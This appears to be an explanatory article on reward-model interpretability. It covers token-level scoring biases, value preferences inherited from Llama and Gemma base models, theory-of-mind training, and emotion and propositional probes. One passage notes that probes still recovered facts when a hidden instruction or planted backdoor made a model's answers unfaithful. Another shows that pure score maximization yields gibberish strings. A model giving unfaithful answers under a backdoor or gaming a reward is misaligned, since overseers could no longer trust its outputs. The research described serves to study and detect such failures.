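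Testing translations and close synonyms would show whether the model at least scores concepts. If these get similar scores but "saves its market" and "stuck with the noise" get different ones, the model is behaving like Ann at the gym door. If even translations get different scores, it is responding to words. The test also needs pairs in which a small change of wording describes a different outcome, such as "the council voted to keep the market" and "the council voted not to keep the market". Without them, a model could pass by giving everything the same score.

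The researchers would also have to ask the model whether the two descriptions, given the background facts, refer to the same outcome. If it wrongly answers no, the difference in scores may come from a reasoning error that a more capable model might not make. If it answers yes and still scores them differently, more knowledge of the world won't remove the difference, and the designer has to decide whether to train it away.

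## What trained models respond to when they score

Paraphrase tests show that wording can change a reward model's score, but not which words or ideas change it most. For one-token answers, researchers can find out by testing every possible answer, because a language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. They choose a prompt, give the reward model each token in turn as the complete answer, and rank the scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search, with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

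The study tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each was trained from an existing language model, called its base model. Six started from Meta's Llama, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and four from Google's Gemma, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000.

Even two models by the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code, but the second-lowest went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear often in the unsafe responses a model learns to reject, so the model has learned to give the words themselves low scores.

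To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ of 0.55), while a model and the visitors agreed on about 65% (τ of 0.29). The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of more than 7,000 topics, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, which could explain some of their disagreement with the models but not the models' disagreement with each other. For example, five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

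Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive or negative each word is, this effect remained in two of the ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, five when it asked for the greatest, and eight when it asked for the worst. The researchers suspect the effect carries over from the base model, which learned to predict common words.

### What a one-word score is a score of

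The prompt turns a one-word answer into a claim. If the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever, "love" means that love is the greatest thing ever. If it asks for the worst thing, the same word means that love is the worst thing ever. A model that gave each word a fixed score would rank the words the same way for both prompts.

We can separate the two influences by splitting a word's scores into an average and half the difference:

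$$m = \frac{r_{\text{best}} + r_{\text{worst}}}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{worst}}}{2}$$

A word that scores 3 as the best thing and −5 as the worst has m = −1 and d = 4, so its score depends a lot on the claim. A word that scores −9 both times has m = −9 and d = 0. The two prompts may have different zero points, which would shift m and d, but each shift is the same for every word, so we can still compare words.

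The models' scores depended on both the word and the claim it made. Unpleasant words generally scored higher than pleasant ones as the worst thing, as they should. But many tokens scored low as both the greatest and the worst thing, which means the models were partly scoring the word itself. A few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored high as both. When Christian and colleagues searched one model for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, they found "Jews" for both the greatest and the worst thing.

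A model's scores for one-word answers don't determine how it scores a whole sentence. A model that adds up word scores and a model that tracks who feels what could give the same score to every one-word answer, including "Ben", "Cara" and "displeased", but different scores to "Cara is pleased that Ben is displeased".

Trying every longer answer isn't practical. At a million answers a second, scoring each of Llama's 128,000 tokens on its own takes about an eighth of a second, all pairs take four and a half hours, and all sequences of three take 66 years. For longer answers, the researchers repeatedly swapped tokens in a starting string, using the model's gradients to find swaps likely to raise the score. This produced high-scoring strings such as an ungrammatical jumble about "authentic Love". The result shows what a system might write if it did nothing but maximize the score, but it is little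 evidence of how the model scores ordinary sentences.

### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated why one model favored love and the other freedom. They used psychologists' lists of words for two kinds of value: agency, which covers a person's own goals (words like "success" and "capability"), and communion, which covers relationships (words like "love" and "friends"). Across 27 versions of the positive prompt, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Across 27 prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the difference between the models depends on what an answer claims as well as which word it uses.

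The same difference appears in the base models. The researchers looked at how probable a small Gemma and a small Llama considered each word as an answer, and found the split even in the versions that had only learned to predict text. To search the whole vocabulary for differences, they treated the step from Gemma to Llama as if a reward model had caused it. If Gemma gives an answer probability p and Llama gives it q, the answer's implicit score is

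$$\frac{p + q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

The second factor, the log difference, is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under the usual method of training with a penalty for drifting from the base model. The first factor, the average probability, keeps the score near 0 for tokens that both models find very unlikely. If "Freedom" had a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama, its score would be 0.3 × 1.61 ≈ 0.48. A meaningless token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger log difference, 6.9, but its score is almost 0. Of the roughly 85,000 tokens that the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

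Published reward models differ in more than their base model, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In runs on a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap. That many pairs didn't close a similar gap between these models and ones built on the open language model Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write and may have preserved its preferences too.

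Since the data and settings were the same, the base model must have caused the difference. These experiments don't show which base model is closer to what people want, or how much the difference matters when a reward model compares two long answers about tax law.

### Keeping track of who feels what

A neural network can avoid the role confusion of additive scoring, but only if it tracks who feels what. Most of the evidence comes from language models that answer questions about stories, but it is also relevant to reward models because they start out as language models.

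Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe. In a typical test story, Sergio moves a banana, and Joseph may or may not see him do it. The question is whether Joseph thinks that Sergio thinks the banana is still in its old place. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) checked eight popular theory-of-mind datasets and found that four allow shortcuts. In one of them, a model can get 95% of the answers right by giving the object's location when the first person named in the question left the scene, ignoring what everyone else believes.

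The researchers used the other four datasets to train Qwen models with 7 billion parameters to reason in writing before answering, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 46% to 89% on the OpenToM stories, and from 36% to 76% on questions about whether a character's attitude was positive, negative or neutral. They then made small changes that reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy on the stories fell to 81%. A model trained to answer without reasoning fell from 83% to 66%, so it had probably relied more on superficial cues.

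About half of the trained model's genuine mistakes came from losing track of the person or object in question. For example, it might answer a question about what Joseph thinks Sergio believes by saying what Joseph believes. To target this error, Zhong and colleagues added a reward for labeling the roles. For each level k of the question, the model names the person whose mind the question is about, âₖ, and the target of that person's thought, t̂ₖ. With stars for the correct labels, the extra reward is

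$$R_{\text{tom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat a_k = a_k^* \text{ and } \hat t_k = t_k^* \text{ for every } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The question "What does Cara think Ben feels about the market?" has two levels. At the first, the mind is Cara's and the target is Ben. At the second, the mind is Ben's and the target is the market. A model that labels only one level correctly receives no reward for its labels, though it can still receive the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

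Accuracy rose slightly, from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO, a set of conversations. The model had to write the labels down, which it hadn't done before, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from writing them and how much from the reward for getting them right.

### Nested feelings among several people

Ann, Ben and Cara can also have feelings about one another's feelings. *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can follow such feelings in videos. In one video, a wife sees a forged medical report and wrongly believes that her husband is infertile. He realizes this and infers that she feels wronged. Later he sees her discover the real report and infers that she now feels disbelief and guilt. The right answer to "What does he think she feels?" changes because he knows that her belief has changed.

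The benchmark has 1,922 questions about 258 videos. AI agents wrote the questions from a record of who did what to whom and what each person knew, and people checked the questions. To make guessing harder, the agents favored multiple-choice questions where a model that couldn't see the video spread its guesses evenly over the four options.

| | One person's feelings and motives | Nested feelings |
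|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after special training | 65.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with subtitles | 76.1% | 57.0% |
| People, on a sample of 250 questions | 90–95%, depending on the type | 84.6% |

GPT-5.5 was the best model tested, and newer models may do better. Some of its errors probably come from missing information, because it saw only 64 still frames per video, and adding subtitles alone raised scores on nested feelings by five points. But Hu and colleagues examined the errors of two weaker models and found that they also mixed up different people's points of view. When asked what someone felt before an event, these models often used facts that came out only afterwards.

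The special training included a reward for reasoning from the right person's viewpoint. On its own, this reward added 0.7 points on nested feelings, a slight gain like the one from rewarding attention to the right person in the story experiments. Adding two more rewards, one for claims about people's minds that fit the record and one for conclusions that fit the evidence, raised the gain to 3.3 points.

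### Reading propositions from a network's activity

A network that gives a wrong answer may still contain the right information. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that probes identified the emotion in a text more accurately than the same models did when asked. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the emotion signal is clearest around the middle layers. In a model with 16 layers, it peaked at the tenth.

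An emotion alone is just a concept. Chalmers argues that we need propositional interpretability, which explains an AI system by its attitudes to propositions. If "Ben" and "displeased" are both active in a network, it may be representing that Ben is displeased or that he isn't, and it may be treating his displeasure as a fact or as a goal. The ideal tool would keep a thought log, a running list of entries such as "Goal: the market stays" and "Judgment, with probability 0.8: Ben is displeased". Chalmers expects such a tool to take decades. An ordinary probe tests for one proposition chosen in advance, so it can't reveal a goal nobody thought to test for.

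Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a more flexible kind of probe. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it works roughly as follows:

1. One probe finds the names, and another finds the occupations.
2. The method then looks at a particular part of the network's activity, the binding subspace, where words that belong together have similar values.
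3. It pairs each name with the most similar occupation and writes out the propositions, here WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

If Greg and "nurse" both have the values (1, 0) in the subspace, and Laura and "physicist" both have (0, 1), multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 1 for the right pairs and 0 for the wrong ones. The probes, trained on simple template sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. According to *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, they still recovered the facts in a text when a hidden instruction, a planted backdoor or gender bias made the model's answers unfaithful to that text.

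The method works in a closed world, with a fixed list of properties and relations. A proposition about Greg's job is also simpler than one about Cara's pleasure at Ben's displeasure, in which one person's attitude is the object of another's. There is some evidence that networks represent the roles that such a sentence needs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that probes recovered the subject, verb and object of a sentence with high accuracy in every model tested.

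In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied whose emotions the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents. For each of 171 emotions, they calculated a direction in the model's activity from stories about characters who felt it. They then used texts of the form "Ann is calm but Ben is afraid", followed by another sentence about both people. When the second sentence mentioned Ben, the later layers again showed activity for "afraid", while activity for "calm" stayed low.

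In dialogues, the network represented the current speaker's emotions with one set of directions and the other speaker's with another, nearly perpendicular set. The same held whether the speakers were a user and an AI assistant or two invented characters. The network therefore seems to sort emotions by who is currently speaking, and it can retrieve anyone else's from earlier in the text.

### Where probes go wrong

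A probe's accuracy can be misleading because some facts are easy to guess. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested whether a model tracks which objects are in which of seven boxes, with at most three objects in each. If every box is full, the text mentions 21 objects, and 18 of them are outside any given box. A probe that always predicts "not in this box" is therefore right 86% of the time without having learned anything. The study also found that the model's activity at the final token of a text didn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes.

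Probes may also learn quirks of their training examples. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to recognize a speaker's emotion even when the speaker didn't show it. Choosing among 15 emotions, it was right 76% of the time when the speaker hid the emotion and 39% when the speaker discussed a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content.

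Even a reliable probe shows only that activity in the network correlates with a fact. Chalmers distinguishes this *information* from *use*, which is the effect of the activity on what the system does next. To test for use, researchers change the activity and see whether the behavior changes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) did this along two directions that appear to record which person and which relation the text is about. Moving the activity from one region to another changed the attribute the model predicted, so the model uses these directions to answer questions.

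### From representing a fact to scoring it

A reward model could represent exactly who is pleased by what and still ignore it. In the common design, a linear layer calculates the score from the network's activity h at the end of the text:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

If exchanging Ann's and Ben's feelings changes h by δ, the score changes by w · δ. With δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1), a probe can detect the exchange every time, but the score stays the same. The linear layer is also limited to information that reaches the final token. If the contents of all the boxes don't reach it, everyone's feelings might not either.

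Some emotion directions affect a model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference on the usual Elo scale. Adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303 points. But these directions don't specify who is blissful or hostile, and the choices came from a chatbot, not a reward model. It would take a separate test to find out whether a reward model's score depends on who is pleased by what.

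Such a test could use a game in which Cara and Ann play against Ben. The prompt asks what result Cara hopes for, and the reward model scores two answers made of the same words:

- A: "Ann is pleased and Ben is disappointed."
- B: "Ben is pleased and Ann is disappointed."

In a second version of the prompt, Cara and Ben play against Ann, so B becomes the better answer. A friendly game is better for this purpose than spite about a market, because safety training may have taught the model to mark down any mention of spite. The first measure is how much the preference for A depends on the teams:

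$$D = \bigl[r_1(A) - r_1(B)\bigr] - \bigl[r_2(A) - r_2(B)\bigr]$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores under the two prompts. If the model scores A at 3 and B at −1 under the first prompt, and A at 0 and B at 2 under the second, then D = 4 − (−2) = 6. If the model only gives higher scores when Ann's name comes first, that effect cancels and D is 0. Any difference between the two prompts' zero points also cancels.

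A large D shows that the score depends on the roles, but not which internal activity is responsible. The researchers would next find the activity that links each person to a feeling, using many other names and sentences, and exchange the two links while the model reads answer A. The words stay the same. If r′ is the new score, the share of the effect that passes through this activity is

$$\frac{r_1(A) - r'}{r_1(A) - r_1(B)}$$

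If the score falls from 3 to 2, the share is 1/4, and if it falls to −1, the share is 1. The researchers also need to check that the exchange worked, which they can do by keeping the part of the base model that writes text and asking it who is pleased. If the answer switches from Ann to Ben and the score doesn't move, the model represents the fact without using it to score. If neither changes, they may have altered the wrong activity, so the result doesn't show whether the score depends on who is pleased.

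They should repeat the exchange with random changes of the same size, which might lower any score by disrupting the network. They should also include a prompt where the roles don't matter, such as a request to check the spelling of A. A model that uses the roles properly would give the same score on that prompt before and after the exchange.
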